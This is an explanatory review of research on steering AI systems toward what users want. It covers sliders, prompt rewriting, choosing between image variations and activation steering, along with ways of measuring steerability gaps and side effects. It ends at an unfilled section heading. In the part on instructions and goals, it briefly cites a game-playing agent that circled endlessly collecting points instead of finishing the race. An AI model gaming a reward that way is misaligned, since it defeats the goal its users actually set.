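# Does finer-grained user steering make AI systems better aligned with user intent?

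## What it means to steer an AI system and to match a user's intent

Steering an AI system means doing something, while using it, to move its output or behaviour toward a goal. Users can steer by typing a prompt, dragging a slider, pushing a joystick or approving the next step of a plan. It takes experiments to find out whether finer control brings the result closer to what the user wanted, as one might expect, and both "finer" and "wanted" are hard to define.

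A manager who wants an announcement for a new project could type one request and use whatever comes back, or she could start from a draft and adjust its tone. *DimSteer* (2026) describes a writing tool for the second approach, built on a large language model. It finds stylistic dimensions automatically and offers a slider for each, such as Warmth or Length. When the writer moves a slider, the tool changes the model's internal activations as the model generates the draft, then highlights the text that was added, deleted or modified. The highlighting helps the writer catch side effects, which are unrequested changes that come with a requested one. For example, a warmer draft might leave out the launch date. The manager could also ignore the sliders and rewrite single sentences. Or she could give the whole job to an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of steps by itself, and approve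 each step before the agent takes it.

### What "finer-grained" can mean

Sliders, sentence edits and step-by-step approval all give the manager finer control than a single request does, but in different ways. Control can be finer because it affects a smaller part of the result, because the user can set it more precisely, or because she can use it more often. Editing a sentence changes a small part of the draft. A Warmth slider can be set precisely, but it changes the whole draft. Step-by-step approval lets the manager intervene often, but she can only say yes or no each time. Evidence that one of these helps is therefore weak evidence about the others.

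Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) reviewed 198 interactive AI systems in *How Systems Treat Intent* and noted that a person using ready-made controls can express only what the available parameters represent. If the manager wants the announcement to sound "proud but not smug", she can't specify that with a Warmth slider, even one she can set to two decimal places. *DimSteer* partly avoids the problem by letting writers type instructions alongside the sliders or add a slider by naming a new attribute.

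Users seem to value these kinds of control separately. In a study of AI-assisted photo editing, *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (2026), participants valued being able to state their intentions, to refine or reject single outputs, and to decide when the AI became involved. But users do not always want more frequent control. *PrefIx* (2026), a paper on how agents should adapt to their users, distinguishes people who want an agent to act silently from people who want one confirmation for a batch of related actions. In *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of users' views on system prompts (the standing instructions that shape a chatbot's behaviour), people preferred exercising control in a dedicated settings area to being interrupted in the middle of a task.

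### Instructions, goals and preferences

Fidelity to intent is how closely the result matches what the user wanted, not how good it is in general. A witty, polished announcement has low fidelity if the manager wanted a sober one. The main difficulty is saying what the user wanted.

A user's instruction is the easiest thing to observe, but it is often the wrong thing to match. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) gives the example of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. It also cites an AI agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which circled endlessly collecting points and never finished the race. Gabriel calls the difference between an instruction's wording and its purpose the instruction-intention gap. For example, if a manager asks for "something short" and the system writes two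 lines with no date, it has followed her instruction without achieving her goal.

Alignment in this narrow sense means doing what the user wants. This differs from acting well for everyone, because a user can want something misinformed or harmful, and a system that matched that intent perfectly would cause the harm.

A system that understands the user's goal must still settle details that she has not specified. Ram and colleagues distinguish three reasons why she might not have specified them. She may not care, for example if either bullet points or paragraphs would do. She may know what she wants but not have said it, for example that the Lisbon team must get the credit. Or she may care about a detail such as tone but have no view on it yet, and would form one if she saw two drafts side by side.

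In the systems that Ram and colleagues reviewed, designers usually handled unimportant details with defaults or adjustable parameters. When they assumed the user had an unspoken answer, they had the system propose an interpretation for the user to correct, and when they assumed the user had no answer, they had it generate candidates. Ram and colleagues conclude that how much control the user and the system each have matters less than the kind of intent the user can supply at that moment. This is a useful corrective to the idea that more control is simply better, but the support for it is indirect. The reviewers coded what each design assumed about its users, because they could not learn what users were actually thinking from papers describing the systems, and they did not test whether a better fit between design and intent produced better results.

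The idea that people form preferences while answering questions about them has much older experimental backing. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews a line of studies that includes one on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Players saw pairs of bets like these:

- an 11-in-12 chance to win 12 chips, with a 1-in-12 chance to lose 24;
- a 2-in-12 chance to win 79 chips, with a 10-in-12 chance to lose 5.

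Both bets are worth nine chips on average. Players first chose which one they would rather play, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each. They chose the two about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the other one, even though choosing and pricing should reveal the same ranking. The leading explanation is that people focus on whatever resembles the form of the answer, so they look at the payoffs when asked for a price. When researchers replaced cash prizes with things like cinema passes and dinners, these reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

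Economists tried hard to eliminate the effect. Better incentives and clearer explanations failed, but two teams succeeded in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. These preferences can therefore be stabilized, though not easily.

People sometimes choose software designs that differ from the ones they say they prefer. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), participants described their taste in words and also chose between pairs of screens. Some who said they preferred minimal designs picked denser layouts when the extra information made browsing easier. A system that relied only on the written descriptions would have served those people badly.

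Elicitation, or drawing out a user's preferences by asking questions or offering options, can uncover many preferences. In *Elicitive User Interfaces*, Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026) showed ten people AI-generated interfaces for three tasks, one of them drafting a cover letter, and asked what they would keep or change. The participants made 332 requests, partly because the researchers were asking for changes. They often disagreed about the same component. For example, one person wanted a second chart inside a budget pie chart, another wanted a plain list instead, and a third did not need the ratio at all. Participants also gave reasons for not normally voicing such preferences. A polished look made the interface seem finished, and one participant said that after seeing it, "my thinking converged on it". Others knew what they wanted but kept quiet because they feared that a request about one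 part would alter everything else, which is a concern about granularity in the sense of how much a command affects.

This makes fidelity harder to define, because it depends on when the user's intent is measured. If the manager forms her view of the tone while comparing drafts, the final text may closely match the idea she ended with but not the one she started with. A study can reasonably use either idea as its standard, but two studies that use different standards are measuring different things.

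A user with a fixed goal may still fail to reach it. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) defines the steerability gap as the difference in value to the user between the best output a model can produce and the one she gets. Finer control might narrow that gap, but it cannot give her an output the model is unable to produce.

### Two research traditions

Researchers were arguing about how much control to leave with users long before chatbots. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from debates between the computer scientists Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes at two conferences in 1997. Shneiderman argued for direct manipulation, his term for interfaces in which people point at visible objects and act on them through rapid, small, reversible steps with immediate feedback. His FilmFinder displayed some 1,500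 films as coloured dots that changed within a tenth of a second as the user moved sliders for length or year. Maes argued for software agents that learn a person's habits and act for them without waiting for a command. One of her group's agents would sell a second-hand CD, starting at $12 and going no lower than $9.

Shneiderman argued that people who can see what a system is doing can take responsibility for what they do with it, and that they notice things no one would have programmed an agent to look for. In a display of 4,700 juvenile-justice records, for example, odd lines that looked like a software bug turned out to be a group of drug arrests made on one day in one county. Maes's argument was about saving effort. Even if a car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she said, she would still want someone else to repair it, and she did not mind giving up control over the details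 if the job came out well enough. She also suspected that Shneiderman had in mind trained professionals with orderly data, while she was thinking of untrained people facing a web that changed every day.

Neither Maes nor Shneiderman held an absolute position. Maes called agents and direct manipulation complementary, and Shneiderman accepted automation beneath the surface as long as the interface stayed predictable. His best illustration of why predictability matters was an accident. A colleague photographed the second debate with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, unaware that it focused on a narrow area in the centre of the frame. It focused on a poster behind the speakers, and almost all the pictures were unusable.

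Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, set out to combine the two approaches. In a mixed-initiative system, either the person or the machine may take the next step. His example, LookOut, read an incoming email, estimated how likely the user was to want a meeting scheduled, and then acted, asked or waited accordingly. When it acted, it filled in a calendar entry that the user could correct. If the message gave no clear time, LookOut opened the relevant week and let the user pick the hour. One of Horvitz's twelve principles favors "doing less" but doing it correctly when the system is unsure, which in effect makes the automation coarser so that the person can supply the detail.

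The other tradition began with machines that operators controlled from a distance. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied the remote control of underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms, and proposed a scale of ten levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic operation. At level 1 the person does everything. The computer lists the options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it in time. From level 7 it acts first and reports afterwards, telling the person less at each level, until at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

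A single number for a system's autonomy leaves out a lot, because a task has several parts. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four stages, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The manager's agent might collect the project's facts unaided, suggest three headlines and publish nothing without her consent. If she can change the agent's share of the work during use, the system has adjustable autonomy.

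The level of automation is separate from granularity. At level 5 the manager approves what the agent does, but she might approve the finished announcement once or each sentence in turn. The scale also fits poorly when a person and a machine act at the same time. When someone guides a robot arm with a joystick while software corrects the path, the robot combines both sets of commands. Engineers call this shared control, or shared autonomy. Arbitration is the rule that sets how much weight each side's commands get.

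### Three outcomes to keep apart

Researchers can judge any of these designs by its fidelity to intent or by workload, the mental, physical and time demands a task puts on the user. A closer match to intent can take more work. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) gives the example of a person who could write an email alone that matched her preferences perfectly, but might sensibly accept a slightly worse match that took almost no effort. If researchers measured only the match, they would count her choice as a failure.

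Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart developed at NASA in the 1980s. Users rate the mental, physical and temporal demands of the task, as well as their own effort, frustration and performance. The overall score is a weighted average of these six ratings, so it can stay the same while individual ratings change, for instance if a panel of sliders saves time but adds frustration. The performance rating records the user's own opinion of how well she did, so it is not an independent check on the result.

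The remaining outcome is the sense of agency, the experience of causing something by one's own actions. Researchers measure it with ratings or indirect timing tests. It differs from psychological ownership, the feeling that a piece of work is one's own. The manager might feel that she directed every step of the announcement but not that she wrote it.

A user who reports "I felt in control" may not have gotten what she wanted. Both sides in the 1997 debate made the feeling a design goal, with Maes insisting that users "must never feel out of control". But visible settings, quick responses and an undo button can produce that feeling even when the result is a poor match. A placebo control, a setting that appears to work but does not do what it says, might produce it too. Conversely, an agent may deliver exactly the right announcement to someone who felt like a bystander.

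*GenTune* (2025) shows how users' sense of control can differ from how well the output matches their original intent. The tool lets designers refine AI-generated images by selecting and editing labels linked to the prompt. Designers rated it significantly more controllable than a comparison tool, and many attributed this to the labels. Yet one participant remarked that "the output differed from my original idea", and added that it often exceeded expectations. This participant was satisfied, and their idea may have improved as they worked. But a high control rating from them would not measure how close the image came to the original idea. To measure that, researchers need to record the user's goal before the steering starts and compare the result with it afterwards.

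## Measuring whether users can get what they want

A manager who gets a poor announcement from a writing tool can't easily tell whether the model could have written a better one. Vafa and colleagues, who defined the steerability gap, expressed this question as a formula and then designed an experiment to study it.

### Two gaps

The formula describes one user with one purpose. Let r(x) be the value of an output x to that user. X is the set of all conceivable outputs, S is the set of outputs the model can produce, and h is the output the user ends up with after steering. If max r(X) means the highest value of any output in X, then the user's total shortfall is:

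max r(X) − r(h) = [max r(X) − max r(S)] + [max r(S) − r(h)]

The first bracket is the producibility gap, the loss from the model's limits. The second is the steerability gap. Suppose the manager would score the best conceivable announcement at 10, the best one her model can write at 9, and the one she actually gets at 5. Of the five points she loses, one comes from the producibility gap and four from the steerability gap. If an upgrade made the model capable of a perfect 10 but left the steerability gap at 4, she would still get only a 6.

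The output h depends on the user's controls, number of tries and skill. The steerability gap is therefore a property of the model, interface and user together, and the same model can have a large gap with one set of controls and a small one with another.

A small steerability gap is not enough to make a model useful. A model that can draw only one picture of a cat has no steerability gap, since every user gets the best picture it can make, but it is useless to someone who wants a dog.

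### Reproducing a picture the model has already made

The gap is hard to measure because the function r is in the user's head, and even if researchers knew it, they would have to search everything the model can produce to find the best output.

Vafa and colleagues avoided both problems by supplying the goal themselves. They had an image model generate a picture, showed it to a participant, and asked the participant to reproduce it with the same model. The model had just produced the target, so the target was certainly in S. The participant's aim was to come as close as possible to the target, so the value of any image is minus its distance from the target. The best achievable value is zero, and the steerability gap is the distance between the target and the participant's image, as judged by other people.

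The researchers ran this test on 10 text-to-image models, including versions of Stable Diffusion, DALL-E and Flux. They generated 554 target images from captions that the participants never saw. Each of the 277 participants had five attempts per target and saw each result before writing the next prompt.

Raters said they would have been dissatisfied with 60% of the attempts if they had been trying to make the target. They would have been very dissatisfied with 27% and very satisfied with 10%. Differences between models were modest, and larger versions of a model did only slightly better than smaller ones.

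Bad descriptions do not fully explain these results, because participants often described the right picture and the model drew a different one. Raters also compared each participant's first prompt with two images, the target and the image the model had made from that prompt. If a model follows prompts faithfully, its own image should usually fit the prompt better than the target does. But raters thought the prompt described the target better in 54% of cases, and by the fifth prompt this had risen to 62%.

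Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025), in *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, found a related pattern by directly changing a model's internal representations. As the quality of the training data fell, prompts quickly became unable to produce certain concepts, but the researchers could often still produce them by changing the representations.

Some of the measured distance is due to chance, however. Image generators start from random noise, which is determined by a number called the seed. In the main test, each attempt used a new random seed, so even someone who typed the original caption word for word would have got a different picture. Vafa and colleagues also let participants pick the seed, but this made no significant difference, which is unsurprising because there were more than four billion seeds and participants had no hint about which one was right.

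### Does trying again help?

People got only slightly closer to the target image with repeated attempts, even though they could see what the model produced from their earlier prompts. Raters judged the fifth image closer to the target than the first in 62% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The rate ranged from 51% for one version of Stable Diffusion to 74% for Photon-flash.

Vodrahalli and Zou (2023), in *ArtWhisperer*, had already found something similar in an online game. About 2,250 players submitted 51,026 prompts to Stable Diffusion 2.1 to try to match target images, and the game scored each result from 0 to 100. A change to the prompt raised the score only 48.6% of the time, yet the average score rose from 51.9 for players' first prompts to 70.3 by the end. Someone who makes many changes and keeps the best result can make progress even if each change has only about an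 even chance of helping.

So people may improve mainly because they get more draws. Vafa and colleagues tested this with a blind baseline. They gave the language model GPT-4o a participant's first prompt and asked it to write variations, without showing it the target or any of the generated images. They then used DreamSim, an automated measure of similarity designed to mimic human judgement, to find the image closest to the target in each set. GPT-4o achieved 52% of the human improvement with as many rewrites as the participants had, and 87% with 20 rewrites.

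The baseline was stronger than chance, so the result doesn't establish that half of what people achieved was luck. GPT-4o writes fluently, and the researchers asked it for "more detailed" variations, which is a sensible strategy when the target is a detailed picture. The result does show that participants gained surprisingly little from seeing the target and their own mistakes. It also points to a problem for studies of finer control. If a new tool lets people make more attempts, their best result will probably improve even if the tool doesn't help them steer each attempt toward the target.

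*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with better evidence of learning. Across two tasks, 3,750 participants wrote nearly 37,000 prompts. One task was again to reproduce a target image, with at least 10 attempts and a bonus for doing well. Participants using DALL-E 3 got closer to the target than those using the older DALL-E 2. When the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 group's prompts through DALL-E 3, they got only about half of this improvement. The other half came from people writing different prompts when they had the better model.

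That result is hard to attribute to luck, because both groups could try repeatedly. It also means that old prompts leave some of a new model's abilities unused. In the formula's terms, an upgrade can shrink the producibility gap but widen the steerability gap until users adapt.

Automating the adaptation did not work well in this task. A third group used DALL-E 3 while GPT-4 rewrote their prompts, which substantially reduced the benefit of the better model. The rewrites often added details or changed the participant's meaning, according to an MIT Sloan article on the experiment. This is reasonable for someone who wants an attractive picture and has few views about it, but bad for someone with an exact target.

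Vafa and colleagues also ran a smaller version of their test on five language models, with 62 participants and 118 headlines. Each participant had five attempts to get a model to turn an original headline into a target version, without using words that appeared only in the target. One participant had to turn "What James Gandolfini's Son Learned Last Night" into "Progeny of 'Sopranos' Icon: A Critical Analysis of Michael Gandolfini's Artistic Evolution". After five increasingly elaborate instructions, the model produced "A New Voice in Artistic Lineage: Michael Gandolfini Explores Depths of Character".

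Raters were very satisfied with about 17% of the headlines, and they preferred the last attempt to the first about half the time. The ban on words makes this weaker evidence than the image test, because a real user who wanted the word "progeny" in a headline would type it.

### Choosing between pictures

If people struggle to say what they want and models struggle to draw what people say, steering without words might help. Vafa and colleagues built a second interface in which participants wrote one prompt and never edited it. In each of four rounds, the system showed two variations of the current image, and the participant could choose one or keep the current image.

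To create a variation, the system mixed the random noise behind the current image with fresh noise. If z is the current noise, ε is the fresh noise and s is the share of fresh noise, the new noise is:

z′ = [(1 − s)z + sε] / √(s² + (1 − s)²)

The divisor keeps the overall spread of the noise constant. A small s gives a picture similar to the current one, while s = 1 starts again from the same prompt. One version of the interface used random variations. For another, the researchers used reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and reward, to learn how large the variations should be in each round. They ran 60,000 simulated sessions in which a program always picked the image most similar to the target. The learned rule did not depend on the target, so it could also work for a real user whose goal was unknown.

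The researchers then recruited 500 people and compared these interfaces with ordinary prompt rewriting. Everyone used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and had the same number of attempts. Half of the comparison used targets generated from general image captions, and the other half used abstract tile patterns, which are hard to describe. The researchers scored the results with DreamSim.

| How participants steered | Captions: last image closer than first | Captions: average gain in similarity | Tiles: last image closer than first | Tiles: average gain in similarity |
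|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 54.7% | 0.025 | 56.2% | 0.029 |
| Choosing between random variations | 62.0% | 0.040 | 66.8% | 0.053 |
| Choosing between variations of a learned size | 74.2% | 0.053 | 70.7% | 0.072 |

The pictures more than doubled the average improvement, even though they gave participants less expressive control than a prompt did. Participants could use a prompt to ask for a red door, a lower camera angle or one fewer tree. With the pictures, they did not choose the changes, which affected the whole image, and could only accept or reject them. They could not even correct an omission in their first prompt. This result counts against the view that more expressive control must bring people closer to their goal.

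Choosing between images probably helps because recognising a better picture is easier than describing one. The tile patterns give this explanation some support, since the average gain from choosing was largest there. But the difference in how often people improved was larger for the ordinary captions, so the evidence that choosing helps most when an image is hard to describe is mixed.

Part of the advantage also has less interesting explanations. Participants who chose between pictures could keep the current one if the suggestions were worse. Those who rewrote prompts got a new image each time and were scored on the last one, even if an earlier one was better. Letting them return to their best attempt might have narrowed the gap. The learned version had a further advantage because DreamSim was used both as the reward during training and to score the final images.

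The choice of model matters too. Stable Diffusion 1.4 was already old, and the researchers used it because it was open and small enough to modify. In their main test, ordinary prompt rewriting on eight newer models raised average similarity from 0.639 on the first attempt to 0.695 on the fifth. That gain of 0.056 is about as large as the best gain from choosing between pictures on the same kind of target. The participants and models were different, so the two gains are not directly comparable, but they suggest that rewriting prompts may have done badly partly because the older model was bad at following them. The experiment shows that a less expressive control can work better than a more expressive one, but not that it would do so on a model that follows prompts well.

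### Why a narrower model is easier to steer

Limiting the range of images a model can produce can also help people reach their target. Vafa and colleagues showed this by restricting the seeds available to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. One version always used the target image's seed, others allowed two or three seeds, and the ordinary model allowed any seed. Participants got closer to their targets as the number of seeds fell.

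To test how the restriction affected what the model could produce, the researchers took 50 images made by other companies' models and looked for the closest match each version could produce. They could not search every possible prompt, so they tried up to 30 combinations of prompts and seeds for each image. The restricted versions produced worse matches. So although the restriction helped users get images the model could produce, it left the model less able to produce images they might want.

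Designers of simpler interfaces face the same trade-off. A company might replace the free prompt in its writing tool with ten templates, then test the tool by asking people to reproduce announcements made from those templates. The results would look excellent, but the test would not cover a manager whose announcement fits none of the ten. A reproduction test can compare two controls fairly only if both groups work toward the same targets or the researchers also report the producibility gap.

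However, more sophisticated models are not always harder to steer. Participants found DALL-E 3 no harder to steer than the less sophisticated DALL-E 2.

### Overshooting, undershooting and side effects

A distance from the target shows how far a user missed, but not in what way. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for separating the kinds of miss in text rewriting. The method involves no participants, since a program generates the requests and formulas measure the results.

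The method describes any text with four numbers between 0 and 1, for reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. It calculates reading difficulty from sentence length and syllables per word, and formality from the proportions of nouns, pronouns and other parts of speech. The four numbers place each text at a point in a four-dimensional space. A request is an arrow from the source text to the goal, and the model's change is an arrow from the source text to the rewritten text. The steering error is the straight-line distance between the rewritten text and the goal.

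Chang and colleagues split this error into two parts:

- **Miscalibration** is the error along the requested direction, divided by the length of the requested move. It captures overshooting and undershooting.
- **Orthogonality** is the error at right angles to the requested direction, divided by the distance that the text actually moved. It captures side effects.

Suppose a teacher wants to raise the reading difficulty of a passage from 0.2 to 0.6 and keep its formality at 0.5. The model returns a text with a difficulty of 0.5 and a formality of 0.9. Difficulty rose by 0.3 instead of 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. Formality rose by 0.4 when she wanted no change. The text moved √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 in total, so orthogonality is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The text would still pass a test that only checked whether the passage became harder.

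The researchers sent 2,048 such requests to a range of models, using news articles, Reddit posts, chapters of novels and television recaps. A typical request asked for text that was "slightly" longer, "much" less formal and more varied in vocabulary. The program drew goals evenly from the full range of possibilities, so unusual combinations such as "more formal but shorter" counted as much as common ones.

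Larger models came closer to making changes of the requested size. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for the small version of Llama 3.1 to 0.455 for the large one. Side effects were much harder to reduce. The best median orthogonality any model achieved in a single attempt was 0.718, equivalent to moving about 46 degrees away from the requested direction.

Some of these side effects followed a pattern. When the researchers asked Llama 3.3 to make a text harder to read and did not mention formality, it tended to make the text more formal too. Requests that went against this tendency, such as "harder to read and less formal", had a median steering error of 0.535, compared with 0.404 for requests that matched it. Users who want unusual combinations would therefore run into this problem often, while others might never notice it.

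More detailed prompts, which are one kind of finer control, helped only partly. With the small Llama model, specific editing advice improved calibration, bringing the requested change closer to the right size. But side effects, the changes nobody requested, remained severe even when the prompt included the warning that the model "MUST not change anything else".

When the researchers took four rewrites from the small Llama model and kept the one nearest the goal, the median steering error was 0.404, compared with 0.429 for a single rewrite from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. The small model could therefore produce good rewrites but rarely did, so the problem is mostly one of steerability. Repeated sampling is an inefficient solution, however. Each doubling of the number of attempts reduced the median error by at most 0.031, and the test relied on a program that knew the exact goal to choose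 the best rewrite, whereas a person would have to read them all.

Training the model to reduce steering error worked better. In a simpler test with only difficulty and formality, it cut the average error from 0.300 to 0.119. It did not reduce average side effects, partly because the original model avoided them in 13% of cases by returning the text unchanged. When the researchers rewarded the model only for avoiding side effects, these almost vanished, but miscalibration rose by about half, so the model was worse at making the change the user asked for.

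The trained model still made some strange errors. When asked to make a news story less formal, it replaced "thrust into the limelight" with "totally getting roasted" and scattered filler words through the text. The story became less formal, but its average sentence grew from 23 words to 33, and its reading level rose by almost three school grades.

The user might not have agreed that this chatty version was harder to read. The method's main weakness is that its formulas, though consistent and easy to check, are crude substitutes for a reader's judgement. When the researchers had a language model compare original texts with rewrites, its judgements matched the formulas 84% of the time on length but only 67% on variety of vocabulary.

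The method also assumes that users want everything they did not mention to stay exactly as it was. A teacher who asks for a harder passage may expect it to become more formal, or may not care. Ram and colleagues' distinction between details users don't mind about and details they have left unsaid applies here. Only the user could say which of the changes that Chang and colleagues count as side effects would be unwelcome, and which would be harmless or even wanted.

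### Goals that users form themselves

All these percentages come from models that newer ones have since surpassed, so users of current models may fail at different rates. The most recent models in the text-rewriting test were GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, both from spring 2025, and the image models were older still. Jahani and colleagues' experiment appeared in April 2026 but used DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3.

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) evaluates control at several levels of behavioural detail. *GenCtrl* treats a conversation as a control process and estimates which outputs a user could steer a model to, with mathematical bounds on the estimate's error. Even when an output is reachable in principle, users may not work out how to get it.

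Even with newer models, the reproduction test would have a deeper limitation because the experimenter chooses the goal. Participants can see exactly what to aim for and check each attempt against it, while the manager who wants "proud but not smug" has only a half-formed idea. The test is easier than real use in this respect, so it may understate how much trouble people have.

In another respect, the test is harder than real use. Most people who want a picture of a harbour at dusk would accept many different harbours, but the test penalises every misplaced boat. If the model offers a better composition than the target, a participant must reject it, although a real user might happily change her mind. Slovic's bets and Kim and colleagues' interface study suggest that people often work out what they want while looking at the options. A test with a fixed target leaves out that part of steering.

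Closeness to a target also doesn't measure how much effort the steering took. Vodrahalli and Zou came nearer to measuring effort by defining steerability as the expected number of attempts a player needs to score above 80. They grouped scores into five bands, counted how often players moved from one band to another, and used those frequencies to simulate how many attempts it would take to reach the top band. On this measure, pictures of cities and nature were easier to reach than fantasy art. The number of attempts is still only a rough guide to workload, since one prompt may take five seconds and another five minutes.

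Jahani and colleagues' other task suggests how much a fixed goal affects the findings. They asked participants to design a logo for an imaginary organisation from a short description, with no target image. DALL-E 3 again produced better results than DALL-E 2, but this time the change of model accounted for more than 90% of the improvement, and changes in how people wrote their prompts for only about 7%. Automatic prompt rewriting, which had made results much worse when people were trying to match a picture, slightly improved the logos.

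## Sliders, widgets and local edits for text and images

Words are a poor way to ask for an exact amount. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, quote a writer who wanted a chatbot to cut a text to half its length and got one a fifth as long. The writer could only add adverbs and hope to recover some of the lost length. Words are also a poor way to identify one part of something, such as a single lamp in a picture of a crowded street. Sliders, menus and selectable regions could help with both problems, but they work in very different ways, which affects what else changes when the user adjusts something.

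### Turning the words of a prompt into controls

Zhang, Liu and their co-authors developed a technique called Malleable Prompting. A language model picks out the phrases in a prompt that express preferences, and the tool turns each one into a control. Suppose a user asks for a funny blog post in three paragraphs that compares the price and hardware of two phones and includes a table. "Funny" becomes a slider, the number of paragraphs a counter, "price and hardware" a drop-down menu and the table an on-off switch. The user can also select any other words and make a control from them.

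The menu and the counter swap words in the prompt, while the slider changes the probability that the language model gives each possible next word. The tool computes these probabilities with and without "funny" in the prompt, then multiplies the difference between their logarithms by the slider's setting, which therefore acts as a power. If "funny" makes the word "glitter" twice as likely, a setting of 2 makes it four times as likely and a setting of 3 eight times as likely, before the tool rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. At 0, "funny" has no effect. The same arithmetic shows which words in the finished text are there because of "funny", and the tool can highlight them.

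A simpler option is to type "formality: 2/7" into the prompt. Zhang and colleagues compared this with their own method by having another language model rate, from 1 to 7, how strongly each text showed the requested quality. With perfect control, each step up in the setting would raise the rating by one point. Their method raised it by 0.61 points per step on average, and typed numbers raised it by 0.32.

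However, typed numbers worked better for five of the 35 qualities, including friendliness and warmth. This is possibly because chatbots are friendly by default, so adding "friendly" to a prompt barely changes the probabilities, leaving little change for the slider to multiply. The test also used a much wider range of settings than the finished slider allows, so it is only a rough guide to what users would experience.

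Twelve people then used both the tool and an ordinary chat interface with the same model to try to reproduce target versions of an email or an explanation. Each target was defined by four preferences that the researchers had set beforehand, such as a formal tone or a bullet-point plan. Raters who did not know which interface had produced a text checked how many of the four it satisfied. The average was 3.61 with the tool and 3.31 with the chat interface. Participants' ratings of how much control they had rose far more, from 4.08 with the chat interface to 6.25 with the tool, out of 7.

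The blind scoring makes this stronger evidence than most studies of such tools provide, but the targets suited the tool because the researchers built them from preferences about things like tone, length, audience and format, which the controls adjust. A goal such as "proud but not smug" would have been a harder test. The controls also took some work to use. On average, each participant created 29 controls and made 38 adjustments during a task that lasted at most 15 minutes. One participant had to push sliders to the maximum to find out what the middle settings meant, and eight of the 12 said they would rather type a prompt for simple tasks.

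### Sliders from the model's own drafts

*DimSteer* makes its sliders from differences among the model's own drafts, so the writer doesn't have to name a quality such as "funny" first. A slider made from a named quality is no use to someone who dislikes a draft but can't say why.

Suppose the manager asks for an announcement of a project launch. The tool has a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, write 30 drafts, with enough randomness to make them vary. At each word, each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called its internal activations. The tool averages the 21st layer's lists over all the words in a draft. The resulting list can serve as the draft's coordinates in a space with many dimensions.

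The tool analyzes the 30 points with principal component analysis, a standard statistical method. This finds the direction along which the points differ most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they differ most, and so on. The tool keeps the first three directions. If the drafts vary mainly between stiff and chatty, the first direction will probably run from the stiff drafts to the chatty ones.

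These directions have no names, and which end counts as "more" is arbitrary. A second language model compares three drafts from each end, proposes a label of one or two words and marks the end that has more of that quality. If two labels share four letters in a row, the tool treats them as duplicates and keeps only the one whose direction accounts for more of the variation. For an announcement much like the manager's, the labels were Formality, Enthusiasm and Tone. "Tone" is vague, so the tool also shows sample text from both ends of each slider.

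When the writer moves a slider, the model writes the draft again with altered activations. Let h be the list of numbers at layer 21 for the current word, and ‖h‖ its length as an arrow in that space. The directions v₁, v₂ and v₃ each have length 1, and α₁, α₂ and α₃ are the slider settings. The new list is:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ (α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + α₃v₃)

The tool pushes the model's internal state along each slider's direction, in proportion to the size of that state. A setting of 0.5 adds a push half as long as the state, 0 adds nothing, and a negative setting pushes the opposite way. The sliders run from -1.5 to 1.5, a range the researchers chose after checking in pilot tests whether the text stayed fluent and on task.

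When a writer adds a slider by naming a quality, the tool has the model write under two opposite descriptions of that quality. It then uses the difference between the average activations for each description as the slider's direction.

### Less work, but not clearly a better match

Sixteen people revised the same five short drafts twice, once with the sliders and once by typing instructions in a chat. Half used the sliders first. Both interfaces used the same model and could highlight what had changed. All participants had experience writing prompts, and 13 used AI for writing every day. The researchers told them to rely on the sliders in the slider condition, so the study does not test sliders and typing together.

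| Measure | Typing instructions | Moving sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Workload, median (1–7) | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| Mental demand, median (1–7) | 5 | 2 |
| Frustration, median (1–7) | 5 | 2 |
| Average time per task | 5.7 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| Revisions per task, median | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| "I could get the text to match what I had in mind", median (1–7) | 5 | 6 |

The workload score is the average of five ratings: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort and frustration. It fell for all 16 people. They saved time even though they made more revisions and waited about 15 seconds for each new slider setting to take effect.

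Ratings of how well the text matched what people had in mind did not reliably differ between the two methods (p = 0.48), and neither did ratings of success. With only 16 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest difference, so these results don't show that the methods worked equally well. But the large drop in workload is not evidence that the text matched people's intent more closely.

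Fourteen participants said the sliders took less effort, but only nine felt more in control with them. The group split eight to eight on which interface they would rather use for their own writing. One who preferred typing liked having "the freedom to explain what exactly I want". The tasks probably also favored the sliders, since the four that everyone did were short pieces in which style mattered more than facts or structure.

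Participants also gave a lukewarm median rating, 4.5 out of 7, for whether the sliders changed only what their labels described. Thirteen turned on the highlighting to check, and nine left it on throughout the slider tasks.

### Do the sliders reveal intent or supply it?

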